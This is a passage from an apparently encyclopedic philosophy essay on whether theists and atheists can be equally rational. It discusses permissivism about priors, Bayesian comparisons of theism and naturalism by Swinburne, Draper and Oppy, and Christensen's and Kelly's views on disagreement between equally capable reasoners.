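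White could ask why Sally trusts her own standards more than a theist's if she thinks both are equally rational. Schoenfield admits that Sally has no independent reason to do so, but points out that defenders of uniqueness cannot justify their standards without relying on them either.

This reply is only partly successful. Defenders of uniqueness may be unable to prove that their standards are right, but they do not say that rival standards are just as rational. Sally does say this, and she still expects her own standards to be more accurate. Benton, in *Disagreement and Religion*, notes that permissivists have to explain how rationality remains a guide to the truth if some fully rational people will be further from it than others. A permissivist might answer that different standards suit people with different abilities, much as a person who is bad at judging character should rely less on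 first impressions. This may explain some disagreements, but it is hard to see which ability would make 0.01 the right prior for Sam and 0.5 the right one for Ruth.

White's second argument rests on the principle that if some evidence makes it rational for one person to believe a claim, it does so for everyone. The same evidence could not make it rational for someone else to disbelieve the claim. Tokhadze (2022), in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, offers an improved argument of this kind. Schoenfield would reject White's principle, since on her view evidence supports a claim only relative to a set of standards. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, similarly maintain that the usual arguments for uniqueness either misunderstand permissivism or assume what they are supposed to prove. So neither side has an argument that the other has to accept.

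### Priors that come from upbringing

Many people get their standards from the community they grew up in. Schoenfield imagines a believer who has thought at length about the arguments for God and then learns that, with a different upbringing, she would have rejected them and become an atheist on the same evidence.

Compare someone who solves a logic problem and then learns there was a 50% chance that her coffee contained a drug that almost always makes people get such problems wrong. She should clearly become less confident in her answer. One explanation is that her reasoning may have been irrational, and another is that her answer may be false.

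Schoenfield thinks only the first explanation is correct, and that it does not apply to the believer. If the evidence about God permits both theism and atheism, either upbringing could have given her reasonable standards and a reasonable belief. The second explanation would require her to lower her confidence, but it would require the same of everyone whose belief the evidence merely permits. Schoenfield concludes that permissivists should reject the second explanation.

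The argument protects the believer only if the question of God is a permissive case, which Schoenfield assumes but does not try to prove. Someone who finds it obvious that the believer should worry about whether her belief is true, and not only whether it is rational, could treat the example as evidence against permissivism.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

Another defence of permissivism starts from what people want from their beliefs. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. His best-known example is a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and lets it sail. Clifford thought the owner was equally guilty whether the ship sank or arrived safely.

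William James answered that we have two aims, to know the truth and to avoid error, and that they can conflict. We could avoid all error by believing nothing, but we would then miss every truth. According to *James's Epistemology and the Will to Believe* (2011), James accepted Clifford's rule in some circumstances and rejected it in others, but did not explain how much evidence is sufficient. If reasonable people can weigh the two aims differently, they might reasonably disagree about that.

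The philosopher Thomas Kelly developed this idea in 2014 without fully endorsing it. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* discusses a version of his example in which two people have the same evidence that the Democrat will win an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Kelly suggests that each could regard the other's response as reasonable, given the other's aims.

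Horowitz argues that this fails for credences. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the Democrat wins and 0 if not. Someone with a credence of 0.7 can work out how inaccurate each option is likely to be:

- Keeping 0.7: (0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21
- Moving to 0.6: (0.7 × 0.4²) + (0.3 × 0.6²) = 0.22
- Moving to 0.8: (0.7 × 0.2²) + (0.3 × 0.8²) = 0.22

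By this person's own estimate, 0.7 is the best credence to have. Other measures penalise large errors more or less heavily, but on all the standard ones, people expect their own present credence to be the most accurate. On these measures, they also expect to be most accurate if they use Bayes' rule to take in new evidence. So caring more about avoiding error is no reason to move from 0.7 to 0.6. If the two people have the same evidence and both follow the rule, they must have had different priors.

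Moving does lower expected inaccuracy on some measures, but those measures have strange results. If inaccuracy is the unsquared distance from the truth, a person with a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win expects an inaccuracy of 0.42 from keeping it and only 0.3 from moving to 1. By this measure, that person should become certain that the Democrat will win without learning anything new. For credences, then, Kelly's argument depends on the same disputed claim as Oppy's, that more than one set of priors is reasonable.

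James's point works better for belief, because people with the same credence can disagree about whether it is high enough to believe. Suppose that a true belief scores 1 point and suspending judgement scores 0. If a false belief loses 3 points, believing is worthwhile only with a credence above 0.75. If it loses 9, the credence must be above 0.9. So if two people both have a credence of 0.85 in theism, the bolder one could believe in God while the more cautious one remains agnostic.

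According to Jackson, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) hold in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that even one person can sometimes choose between boldly believing and cautiously suspending judgement.

But Jackson points out that different attitudes to risk cannot permit both belief and disbelief. Someone with a credence of 0.85 in theism gives atheism only a 15% chance of being true. If they are willing to risk being wrong, they would do much better to believe theism than atheism, and if they are not, they should suspend judgement. As long as both people consider mistaken belief in God and mistaken disbelief equally bad, James's point may reconcile an agnostic with a theist or an atheist, but not a theist with an atheist.

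### Small differences and opposite beliefs

Benton distinguishes several kinds of permissivism. On the mildest, evidence sometimes permits a range of credences, perhaps a small one. On a stronger kind, evidence can permit either belief or suspended judgement. On the most radical, the same evidence can permit either belief or disbelief. Only this last kind would make both theism and atheism reasonable for people with the same evidence.

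Someone can easily accept the mildest view and reject the most radical one. If Ruth's prior were 0.5 and Sam's were 0.4, the evidence of fine-tuning would raise them to about 0.91 and 0.87, and both would be theists. Suppose that belief requires a credence of at least 0.8 and disbelief requires one of at most 0.2. A theist must then have odds of at least 4 to 1 for God, and an atheist odds of at most 1 to 4, so the theist's odds are at least 16 times the atheist's. If they agree about the strength of all the evidence, their prior odds must also differ by a factor of at least 16, because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number. The elephant and raven examples make it plausible that reason does not settle an exact credence, but they don't show that it permits a difference this large.

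Silva (2023), in *Idealization and Uniqueness in Peer Disagreements*, accepts the radical view for religion and holds that theists and atheists with the same evidence are equally rational. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, grants that permissivism is attractive because it would let us respect everyone in a dispute, but argues that it cannot do this in many philosophical cases.

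Jackson's draft chapter, dated August 2026, is among the newest defences of the radical view. She argues that the same evidence can permit a person to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement, and that this is fairly common. God's existence is one of her examples. A person might find some of the classical arguments compelling and trust friends who report religious experiences, but also find the problem of evil forceful and naturalism satisfyingly simple. Jackson thinks any of the three attitudes would be rational for this person.

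Jackson's first argument concerns evidence of different kinds. The evidence against Lefty and Righty is balanced, so even a small extra clue would make one of them the likelier culprit. But when a football team is deciding whether to sign a quarterback, his excellent statistics may favour signing him while doubts from watching him play count against it. One more good statistic might not make it any clearer which side is stronger. Jackson thinks the evidence then supports no precise probability, only a wide range on both sides of 0.5. She concludes that because the evidence doesn't favour any one attitude, it permits all three. This also gives her an answer to Forrester's question about where to look for permissive cases.

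Her second argument, like Johnson's, is about finding the best explanation of the evidence. Sometimes there are two very good explanations and neither is better overall. Theism may better explain why the world seems designed, while atheism may better explain apparently pointless suffering. Jackson thinks it can then be rational to believe either.

Both arguments have trouble with the obvious alternative of suspending judgement. "Lefty did it" and "Righty did it" may also be two very good explanations, yet Jackson agrees that the detective should believe neither. It is not clear why the detective should be free to choose once the clues against the two suspects are of different kinds. A wide range of probabilities seems to be a reason for caution, just as a tie is. Jackson replies that suspending judgement whenever the evidence is complicated would leave us without beliefs on many ordinary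 and theoretical questions. This is a real drawback, but someone like Feldman may be willing to accept it.

White's pill objection is also a bigger problem for Jackson's view than for Schoenfield's. Sally's standards favour atheism, so she has a reason not to let her belief depend on a pill. Jackson's undecided person has already studied the evidence and may still adopt any of the three attitudes, so it is hard to say what would be wrong with using a pill to settle on one. Jackson lists arbitrariness among the objections that need an answer in a later chapter.

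A less radical starting point may lead to the same result. So far Ruth and Sam have agreed about the strength of every piece of evidence, but real theists and atheists do not. Suppose that two people disagree by a factor of only two about each of four things:

| | Theist | Atheist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of theism | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 times likelier on theism | 5 times likelier on theism |
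| Suffering | 5 times likelier on atheism | 10 times likelier on atheism |
| Reports of religious experience | Twice as likely on theism | Equally likely on both |
| Final odds of theism | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Final credence in theism | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The table treats the three kinds of evidence as independent, so each person can multiply their figures. Each disagreement is small (the priors, for example, are 1/2 and 1/3), but the four differences multiply to a factor of 16, which is just enough to separate belief from disbelief. A defender of uniqueness will say that in every row at least one person is wrong. A permissivist who accepts each small difference and still denies that both final credences are reasonable has to explain why people may differ on each point but not on all of them at once.

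## Theism and naturalism compared as whole theories

Ruth and Sam disagreed about God because they started from different priors. Some philosophers think there are standards that determine, at least roughly, how probable a theory is before we consider any evidence. If so, we can use all the evidence together to compare theism with naturalism, the view that only natural things and causes exist. One side might then be more rational even if no single argument is decisive.

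We can compare theism and naturalism by their *intrinsic probability* and by how strongly each would lead us to expect the evidence. A theory's intrinsic probability depends only on its content, such as how much it claims and how simple it is. Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, calls this one of the most important but least discussed parts of the case for or against God. Bayes' rule combines both factors to give the odds of theism against naturalism.

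The philosopher Paul Draper, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on atheism, compares theism and naturalism to runners in a race. A theory's intrinsic probability is its head start, and its fit with the evidence is its speed.

Theism and naturalism could both be false, for instance if an uncaring creator made the world. Theism could therefore be more probable than naturalism and still probably be false. If it is twice as probable, it might have a probability of only 0.4, with 0.2 for naturalism and 0.4 for everything else. But if naturalism is more probable than theism, that is enough to make theism probably false. If naturalism is nine times as probable, theism has a probability of at most 0.1, whatever other theories there are.

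### Swinburne: a simple God

Swinburne has defended theism in this way since *The Existence of God* (1979). In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010), he judges a theory by how well it predicts the evidence, how well it fits what we know about other matters, how simple it is and how little it claims. A theory of the whole universe has few other matters to fit. He also thinks simplicity counts for more than claiming little, so the comparison between theism and naturalism depends mainly on prediction and simplicity.

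He illustrates simplicity with three pages from an ancient library, in similar handwriting, that form one continuous argument. One explanation is that a single philosopher wrote them all. Another is that three philosophers with similar handwriting independently came up with the same argument, and only page one of the first text, page two of the second and page three of the third survived. Both explanations predict the pages equally well, but the first is far more probable because it needs only one author.

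Swinburne thinks God is simple in the same way, because God is one person with unlimited power and no desires that conflict with reason. He derives the other divine qualities from these. A being that can choose among all possible actions must know what they are, and if it sees which are good and has no contrary desires, it will do good. To keep God free, Swinburne gives up the usual claim that God already knows all of his own future choices. He argues that a physical starting point for the universe would be more complicated, because it would need particular powers in particular amounts, such as an exact mass and charge.

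Critics dispute that an unlimited being is simpler than a limited one, or at least that its simplicity makes it more probable. "All swans are white" is a simpler claim than "93% of swans are white", but a single black swan would refute it. Similarly, "unlimited power" is a short description, but it claims a great deal.

Swinburne's best reply is that scientists often favour bold claims of this kind. Under Newton's law, every particle attracts every other particle in the universe with a force that depends on the square of the distance between them. Countless rival laws, with an exponent very slightly different from 2, would have fitted the measurements of 1689 just as well, so the reason to prefer Newton's law must have been its simplicity. This is good reason to think simplicity can outweigh boldness, but it doesn't show by how much in the case of God.

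Draper raises a different difficulty with a theory he calls *aesthetic deism*, in which the creator has all of God's power and knowledge but cares more about an interesting story than about anyone's welfare. This theory seems about as simple as theism, and it predicts our world's mixture of good and evil much better, since good stories usually contain a struggle. Swinburne would answer that this creator needs an extra desire to explain why it does not do what is best. But that assumes that anyone who judges an action to be good automatically wants to do it, and Draper points out that most theories of motivation deny this.

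### From a low start to one half

Swinburne grants that theism starts with a low probability, though he thinks its rivals start lower still. He argues that the probability of theism rises as he adds each piece of evidence: that there is a universe, that it is orderly and beautiful, that it contains conscious beings, that these beings have the nature and needs they do, and that people report miracles. He also argues that evil does not lower the probability decisively. A review of the second edition of *The Existence of God* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the aim of this stage as showing that God's existence is not improbable. Swinburne then relies on religious experience to raise that probability above one half.

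Jäger (2017), in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, examines the numbers. Swinburne suggests, only as a rough illustration, that the evidence has a probability of 1/3 if God exists. Suppose theism starts at 0.01. The probability that God exists and the evidence occurs is then 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. Everything now depends on the probability that the evidence occurs *without* God:

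| Probability that there is no God and the evidence occurs | Resulting probability of theism |
|---|---|
| 0.00033 | 0.91 |
| 0.0033 | 0.5 |
| 0.033 | 0.09 |

A tenfold change in this one figure turns an even balance into a clear result for either side, and nobody can estimate the figure that closely. In his first edition Swinburne called it "very, very much lower" than theism's starting probability. The philosopher Winfried Löffler objected that figures fitting this description can make theism almost certain, even before religious experience is counted. Jäger thinks such a result is too good to be true, and finds little independent argument for the figures that give a probability of one half. Swinburne's method organises the evidence clearly, but someone who doubts his conclusion can reasonably doubt the figures too.

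### Draper: modesty and coherence

Draper denies that simplicity matters in its own right. According to *Potential Objections to Swinburne's Cosmological Argument* (2014), he thinks a theory's starting probability depends only on its *modesty* and *coherence*. A theory is more modest when it claims less, which leaves it fewer ways of being false, and more coherent when its parts fit together better. In *Simplicity and natural theology*, Draper argues that whatever is right about Swinburne's standard of simplicity follows from coherence.

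For example, every emerald found so far is green. That is consistent with both the theory that all emeralds are green and the theory that emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards. Swinburne prefers the first theory because it is simpler. Draper could prefer it because its claims about early and late emeralds fit together better.

The two approaches disagree about God. Draper starts with two theories about where minds come from. According to *source physicalism*, the physical world came first and produced minds, while according to *source idealism*, something mental came first and produced the physical world. The theories are symmetrical, so Draper gives them the same intrinsic probability. Theism is a very specific kind of source idealism, in which the source was a single mind that was eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.

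Suppose source physicalism and source idealism each start with a probability of 0.4, and theism gets a tenth of source idealism's share, or 0.04. Source physicalism then starts ten times as probable as theism. If the evidence favours neither source physicalism nor theism, theism's final probability is at most 1/11, or about 0.09.

Swinburne can contest the figure of a tenth. If simplicity matters as much as he thinks, theism, as the simplest kind of source idealism, might get three-quarters of that theory's probability and start at 0.3, against 0.4 for source physicalism. Draper's comparison shows that theism cannot start ahead of source physicalism if source idealism and source physicalism are equally probable. How far behind it starts depends on how much weight to give simplicity.

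If any rival to theism is ten times as probable as theism, theism must be improbable, however vague the rival is. This holds even though a theist might also complain that it is unfair to compare a detailed theory with such a vague one. However, a vague theory may not give us much reason to expect the evidence. For example, many versions of source physicalism might lead to a universe without life.

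### Evidence at the right level of detail

Draper therefore has to argue that the evidence does not favour theism enough to make up for its lower initial probability. He accuses defenders of theism of the "fallacy of understated evidence", which is counting a general fact in favour of theism while leaving out more specific facts that count against it.

Consciousness is his clearest example. The existence of conscious minds is less surprising if the source of everything is a mind. But our minds also depend heavily on our brains. Source physicalism would lead us to expect that. Theism gives us less reason to expect it, because if God exists, at least one mind needs no brain, and ours might have been more independent than they are. If consciousness is five times more likely on theism, and its dependence on the brain is five times more likely on source physicalism, the two facts together favour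 neither view.

Draper makes a similar point about fine-tuning. Even if God is more likely than chance to produce a universe that permits life, it is surprising that a universe made for life has so little of it, and that we, the most impressive creatures we know of, are so violent. Theists can add specific facts of their own, and Draper grants that theism predicts moral agents better than source physicalism does. He calls his overall case strong but controversial.

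### Pain and pleasure

In 1989 Draper asked which theory would better lead us to expect the whole pattern of pain and pleasure we find, whereas Rowe had asked whether some suffering is pointless. Draper compared theism with the *hypothesis of indifference*, on which neither kind nor cruel supernatural persons are responsible for the nature or condition of sentient beings on earth. This hypothesis is more modest than naturalism because it doesn't rule out the supernatural altogether.

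Jeffery Jay Lowder illustrates the pattern in Internet Infidels' *In Defense of an Evidential Argument from Evil* (2016). A teenager asleep in a burning hotel feels the heat, wakes up and escapes. Pain also protects animals that cannot learn any moral lesson from it. But an animal trapped in a forest fire, like Rowe's fawn, keeps feeling pain even after it can no longer escape.

If evolution were unguided, we would expect all three. Pain evolved because it generally helps animals survive and reproduce, and natural selection cannot turn it off whenever it is useless. A good God, however, would allow pain only for morally sufficient reasons. It would be a remarkable coincidence if those reasons required exactly the pain that evolution would have produced anyway. Draper concludes that, other evidence being equal, theism is probably false.

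Craig replies, as sceptical theists do, that God may have reasons for allowing such pain that we do not know of. Draper answers that God may equally have unknown reasons to *prevent* it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A sceptical theist can object that not knowing which reasons are more likely does not show that they are equally likely. But if we know so little about God's reasons, the fine-tuning argument is weaker too.

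Craig also appeals to Christian doctrines, such as the idea that the purpose of life is to know God and not to be happy. Lowder replies that this gives no reason to expect pain in animals that cannot know God. And even a doctrine that does predict the evidence helps theism only as far as the doctrine is likely to be true, given theism. Suppose the pattern of pain has a probability of 0.5 on the hypothesis of indifference and 0.01 on theism without a certain doctrine. The doctrine would raise this to 0.5, but has only a 10% chance of being true if God exists. The probability of the pattern given theism is then

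(0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.059

The doctrine reduces indifference's advantage from 50 to 1 to about 8 to 1, but does not remove it.

In 1997 Draper added evolution itself as evidence for naturalism. If naturalism is true, living things could hardly have come about in any other way, whereas God could have created each species separately. Craig objected that naturalism makes the existence of life almost impossible in the first place. Lowder's *Draft: William Lane Craig on the Evidential Argument from Evolution* replies that Draper takes the existence of life as given and asks only how it developed. Lowder is right about Draper's argument, but Craig's point still matters when theism and naturalism are compared overall. If the existence of life were a hundred times more likely on theism, and the facts about evolution and pain were a hundred times more likely on naturalism, the two would offset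 each other.

### Oppy: the same explanations with fewer commitments

Oppy (2017), in *An Argument for Atheism from Naturalism*, summarises his own comparison in three steps:

1. Naturalism is simpler than theism.
2. Naturalism explains all the data at least as well as theism does.
3. Naturalism implies atheism, so we have good reason to prefer atheism to theism.

He supports the second step in *Arguments for Atheism* by going through the data topic by topic. For each topic he lists the possible explanations and argues that a naturalist can match whatever a theist says. The first topic is why anything exists at all:

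| Kind of answer | Theist | Naturalist |
|---|---|---|
| It has always been there | There has always been a God | There has always been a natural world |
| It had to be there | God could not have failed to exist | The first natural state could not have failed to exist |
| There is no further reason | God just exists | The first natural state just exists |

Oppy treats fine-tuning in the same way. If theists say that God had to favour life, naturalists can say that the constants had to permit it. If nothing fixed the matter at the start, chance settled it on either view. He also argues that theism has no advantage in explaining morality, consciousness or reason. Theists believe in God as well as the natural world, so he concludes that naturalism is the better theory because it is simpler.

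Theists can contest both of the first two steps. Oppy counts the kinds of things and causes in a theory, so theism has at least one more than naturalism. Swinburne judges a theory by the simplicity of its starting point, and holds that complicated consequences don't make it less simple. On his view, theism starts with one simple being, and the natural world is a consequence. McNabb (2022), in *Ockham on the Side of the Angels*, argues that theism is also simpler for people who accept a scholastic metaphysics, the medieval framework in which things have existence in different degrees by sharing in a higher source.

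The better objection is to the second step. If the constants had to have the values they do, that would explain why they permit life, but the bare idea that they had to have *some* values gives no reason to expect these. The naturalist must either accept that life was improbable or add the life-permitting values to the theory, which makes it less modest. A good God, by contrast, might be expected to want living things. Oppy can answer that theists have also added something, a God with that preference. That reply is fair against someone who believes in a creator and then adds an interest in life to explain the constants, but it is less effective against Swinburne, who derives God's goodness from power and freedom. The dispute then depends again on whether that derivation works.

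### Do the standards repeat the dispute?

If theists choose standards that favour theism, and atheists choose standards that favour naturalism, comparing whole theories will only move the disagreement to the choice of standards. This seems to happen with simplicity. In a passage that the blog post *Simplicity, Theism, and Naturalism* (2014) quotes, Pruss argues that naturalists have no right to use simplicity at all, so accepting naturalism because it is simple is "to cut the branch one is sitting on". His reason is that theists can explain why simple theories tend to be true, since God might have wanted an elegant universe, but naturalists have no such explanation.

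Naturalists can reply that everyone, including anyone arguing that God exists, needs some way of choosing between theories that fit the same data. If we could trust simplicity only after establishing theism, Swinburne could not use simplicity to establish it.

The standards do not follow entirely from people's views about God, however. Draper thinks that modesty and the facts about pain count against theism, yet he subtitled an essay in the early 2000s *Confessions of a Practicing Agnostic*, so a person can hold this view without being an atheist. Philosophers can also test the standards on neutral examples, such as emeralds, gravity and the pages from the library. But Swinburne's and Draper's standards lead to the same conclusion in most of these cases, and we cannot use those cases to decide which standard to trust if the two disagree about theism.

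### Burden of proof and the case for agnosticism

Some atheists think they do not need to show that naturalism is the better theory. The English philosopher Antony Flew argued in 1972 for a presumption of atheism, and Bertrand Russell compared God to a china teapot orbiting the sun, which nobody can disprove but nobody believes in. On this view, theists have the burden of proof, and if their arguments fail, we should conclude there is no God.

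Having no reason to believe a claim is not, as a general rule, a reason to reject it. For example, having no reason to think a coin will land heads is no reason to think that it won't. Restricting the rule to claims that something exists doesn't help. Intelligent life in distant galaxies, like Wykstra's fleas, could easily exist without our noticing it, so our lack of direct evidence for it is no reason to deny that it exists. An atheist can use the argument from hiddenness to argue that we would expect to have evidence of God if God existed, but theists dispute that argument, so atheists are not entitled to presume its conclusion from the start.

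Draper's argument about modesty is a better version of the same idea. If theism starts out very improbable and the evidence favours neither side, theism remains very improbable. Similarly, we disbelieve in the teapot because we know of no way it could have got into orbit and it is only one of countless objects that might be there. But theists deny that belief in God is an arbitrary guess of this kind. Oppy, though an atheist, also rejects any general presumption against claims that something exists, and doubts that the burden of proof matters much to this dispute.

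The British philosopher Robin Le Poidevin uses the same two parts of the comparison to argue for agnosticism:

1. We have no firm basis for judging that theism or atheism is intrinsically more probable.
2. We have no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours one over the other.
3. So we have no firm basis for judging that either is more probable, and nobody knows which is true.

He uses "theism" in a broad sense that does not require God to be all-powerful. He supports the first premise by saying that nobody can show this broad claim to be more or less specific than its denial. The second premise is plausible because "there is no God" covers many different theories, and nobody has worked out how well they predict the evidence on average.

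Draper replies that we might not need to compare theism with atheism as a whole. Suppose we were sure that theism is at most twice as probable as physicalism before we consider the evidence, and that the evidence favours physicalism by at least twenty to one. Physicalism would then be at least ten times as probable as theism, so theism would be very improbable even if both of Le Poidevin's premises were true. This is a good objection to Le Poidevin's logic, but the disputes about simplicity and pain make it hard to be sure of any such figures.

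Even if Le Poidevin is right, theists and atheists can both be reasonable, since a belief can be reasonable without amounting to knowledge. A stronger kind of agnosticism holds that neither belief is permissible. To establish that, an agnostic would have to show that no reasonable way of weighing the evidence favors either side strongly enough to permit belief.

### What a win would show

Someone who weighs all the evidence and finds naturalism even slightly more probable than theism must have a credence in theism below one half, which is too low for belief in the ordinary sense. So on any one assessment of the evidence, theism cannot be less probable than naturalism and still be reasonable to believe.

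Swinburne describes a weaker kind of belief that does not require a credence above a half. A football fan may say "I believe Liverpool will win the cup" and mean only that Liverpool is more likely to win than any other team. Jäger suggests that this weaker belief may be enough for religious faith, which also involves trust, hope and a way of life. A theist could then have a credence of 0.4 in God, as long as they gave every rival view a lower one. But their credence that there is no God would be 0.6, so they would still consider atheism more probable than theism.

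A further question is whether people who assess the evidence differently are unreasonable. Suppose for simplicity that theism and naturalism are the only theories worth considering, and that belief requires a credence of at least 0.8. If reasonable assessments range from ten to one for naturalism to five to one for theism, reasonable credences in God range from about 0.09 to 0.83. Some theists would then be reasonable, even if most of these assessments favoured naturalism. If every reasonable assessment instead favoured naturalism by at least two to one, nobody with that evidence could reasonably have a credence in God above 1/3.

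Winning the comparison therefore shows that the other side is unreasonable only if everyone is rationally required to use roughly the winner's standards and estimates. Oppy does not claim that his own comparison meets this condition, since he thinks reasonable people can start from different priors. Draper's argument would be a stronger challenge to theists if everyone had to accept his standards, because it puts theism so far behind that small differences in judgement would not change the result. But Swinburne's reply about Newton's law gives theists a serious reason to reject those standards.

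Some faults in comparing theism with naturalism are faults whichever standards are right. A theist who counts consciousness in God's favour but ignores its dependence on the brain leaves out relevant evidence, as does an atheist who counts the pattern of pain against God but ignores the existence of a universe with living things in it. Someone on either side who takes all of this into account is more reasonable than an opponent who does not, even if the evidence permits both conclusions.

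## Two diners with different totals: what a disagreement between equals shows

Someone who has weighed all the evidence about God still has to consider that other capable people have weighed it and reached the opposite conclusion. Philosophers mostly use simple, nonreligious examples to study the effect of learning about such a disagreement.

The best-known example of a disagreement between equals comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill equally. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has had more wine, and neither feels surer than usual. Christensen thinks the diner who got $43 should clearly become less confident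 of it and consider the two answers about equally likely.

In his paper *Disagreement*, Oppy discusses a similar case and contrasts it with a conversation between two colleagues in a café. One of them is counting who will be at a conference. Two people are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she says that makes four. The other sincerely replies that 2 + 2 is not 4. Until then, she had no reason to think him less capable than herself. Yet almost everyone agrees that she need not become any less sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and that she should conclude that something has gone wrong with him.

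We need to know why the two cases differ before we can say whether a theist who meets an equally capable atheist should respond like the diner or the colleague in the café.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

When her friend gets a different total, the diner learns that at least one of them has made a mistake, and that it may have been her. She learns nothing new about the bill, which both of them could already read. Her friend's answer is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence rather than about the disputed question. You would get the same kind of evidence by learning that your coffee may have contained a drug that ruins people's logic.

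The mere possibility of disagreement does not have this effect, because the diner always knew that she sometimes makes mistakes and that a friend might get a different total. Learning that a friend did get a different total gives her new evidence that she has made a mistake this time. Christensen says it would be grossly irrational for her to remain as confident as before if seventeen expert calculators all told her that the answer was $45.

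*Conciliationism* is the view that one should move towards a peer's opinion on learning that the peer disagrees. On the simplest version, the equal weight view, a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives the example of an agnostic with a credence of 0.5 in God and an atheist with a credence of 0.1, who would both have to move to 0.3. A theist at 0.9 and an atheist at 0.1 would meet at 0.5, which fits Feldman's advice that both should suspend judgement. The *steadfast view* is that one may sometimes or always keep one's opinion when a peer disagrees.

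Neither view is plausible in its most extreme form. If we must always revise our beliefs when an equal disagrees, the colleague in the café should start to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4, and if we never have to, the diner may go on insisting on $43.

### Judging the other person fairly

Suppose the diner reasons, "The answer is $43. My friend got $45, so she must have made the mistake." Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any disagreement, including that of the seventeen experts. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, rules it out with a principle he calls Independence. When the diner decides how far to trust her friend's answer, she may not rely on the reasoning that led to her own. She may consider their past results, how tired each of them is and how much each has drunk, but none of these favours her here.

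The philosopher Adam Elga supports the equal weight view with an argument about horse races. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of close finishes without learning the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After enough disagreements, she could be almost certain that she was the better judge, even though she had learned only how often they disagreed. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that she should be only 50% confident each time.

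The case of 2 + 2 looks like a counterexample to Independence. The colleague seems to dismiss the denial because she is so sure of the answer, and the philosophers Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey have used similar cases against the principle. But great confidence doesn't by itself justify ignoring a peer. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend has one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, and the ticket's number is the sum of three six-digit numbers printed on it. You add them in your head, get a total that doesn't match the winning number, and are more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket has lost. Then your friend does the sum and announces that she has won. If you know she isn't joking, your confidence should fall a long way.

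Christensen explains the difference by considering how each person probably reached their answer. People often make mistakes in mental arithmetic without noticing, so in the restaurant one of the friends has probably made one, and either is equally likely to have done so. If the friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the diner could have stayed confident of her own answer, because she would have an easy and very reliable check that rules out $450 and no reason to think her friend had used it.

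Hardly anyone gets 2 + 2 wrong by accident. If someone denies that it is 4, the likely explanations are unusual, such as that he is joking, lying, drugged or ill. The colleague can rule out most of these for herself, because she knows that she is sincere and feels clear-headed, but she cannot rule them out for him. Christensen takes this explanation largely from Lackey and uses it to defend Independence against Lackey's objection. The colleague relies on facts about her method's reliability and her own condition, not on the claim that 2 + 2 = 4.

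In this respect the dispute about God is much more like the restaurant than the café. Many sincere, clear-headed people hold each view, so neither side can assume that the other is joking or ill. The arguments are also long and difficult, and a person could easily misjudge them without noticing.

### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose you and I have the same evidence about a claim, and your credence in it is 0.2 while mine is 0.8. Suppose too that 0.2 is the right response to the evidence, and I have badly overestimated how strongly it supports the claim. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5. Kelly allows that you may have to move a little, but finds it quite implausible that you should have to move as far as I do, since you assessed the evidence correctly and I did not.

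In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one person arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. The equal weight view seems to make this credence reasonable, although both original credences were further from 0.3 than a guess of 0.5 would have been. Kelly doubts that people can reach a reasonable belief so easily.

He instead defends a "total evidence view", on which what we should believe depends on both the original evidence and what we know about the conclusions people have drawn from it. As Benton explains, someone who has assessed strong evidence correctly may sometimes keep their belief and become only a little less confident. If the evidence about God in fact strongly supports atheism, an atheist who has recognised this may have less reason to change their view than a theist does. The reverse holds if it strongly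 supports theism.

But each of them will think they are the one who assessed it correctly. Christensen imagines a doctor who works out the dose of a medicine for a patient and then learns that she herself had earlier taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. Even if she is one of the other 1% and her answer is right, she would be wrong to give the medicine without asking someone to check the dose, because she cannot reasonably be confident in her answer. Similarly, people who have reasoned correctly should still take into account evidence that they may have made a mistake.

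Christensen agrees with Kelly that the original evidence still counts. Conciliationism, as he understands it, concerns the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. In Kelly's first example, I had two reasons to lower my credence of 0.8, because the original evidence and your opinion both supported a lower one. When I move to 0.5, I respond to your opinion but don't correct my original mistake, so my new credence is still not fully reasonable. The same is true of the pair who settle on 0.8.

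This answers much of Kelly's objection, but the two philosophers still disagree about the person who was right. If you were that person, Christensen thinks you should end up at about 0.5, while Kelly thinks you should stay somewhere below that. Kelly argues that our opposing opinions roughly cancel out, so the original evidence should tip the balance. Christensen replies that you cannot count your own opinion as a second piece of evidence, because it is only the result of the reasoning you are trying to check. A bystander could weigh both opinions against each other, but you have only mine to check yours against.

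Excellent philosophers also disagree with conciliationists about conciliationism itself. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said he was significantly less confident in the view than he would be if they all accepted it. He added that he was probably still "a bit more confident" than the view allows.

### Are theists and atheists peers?

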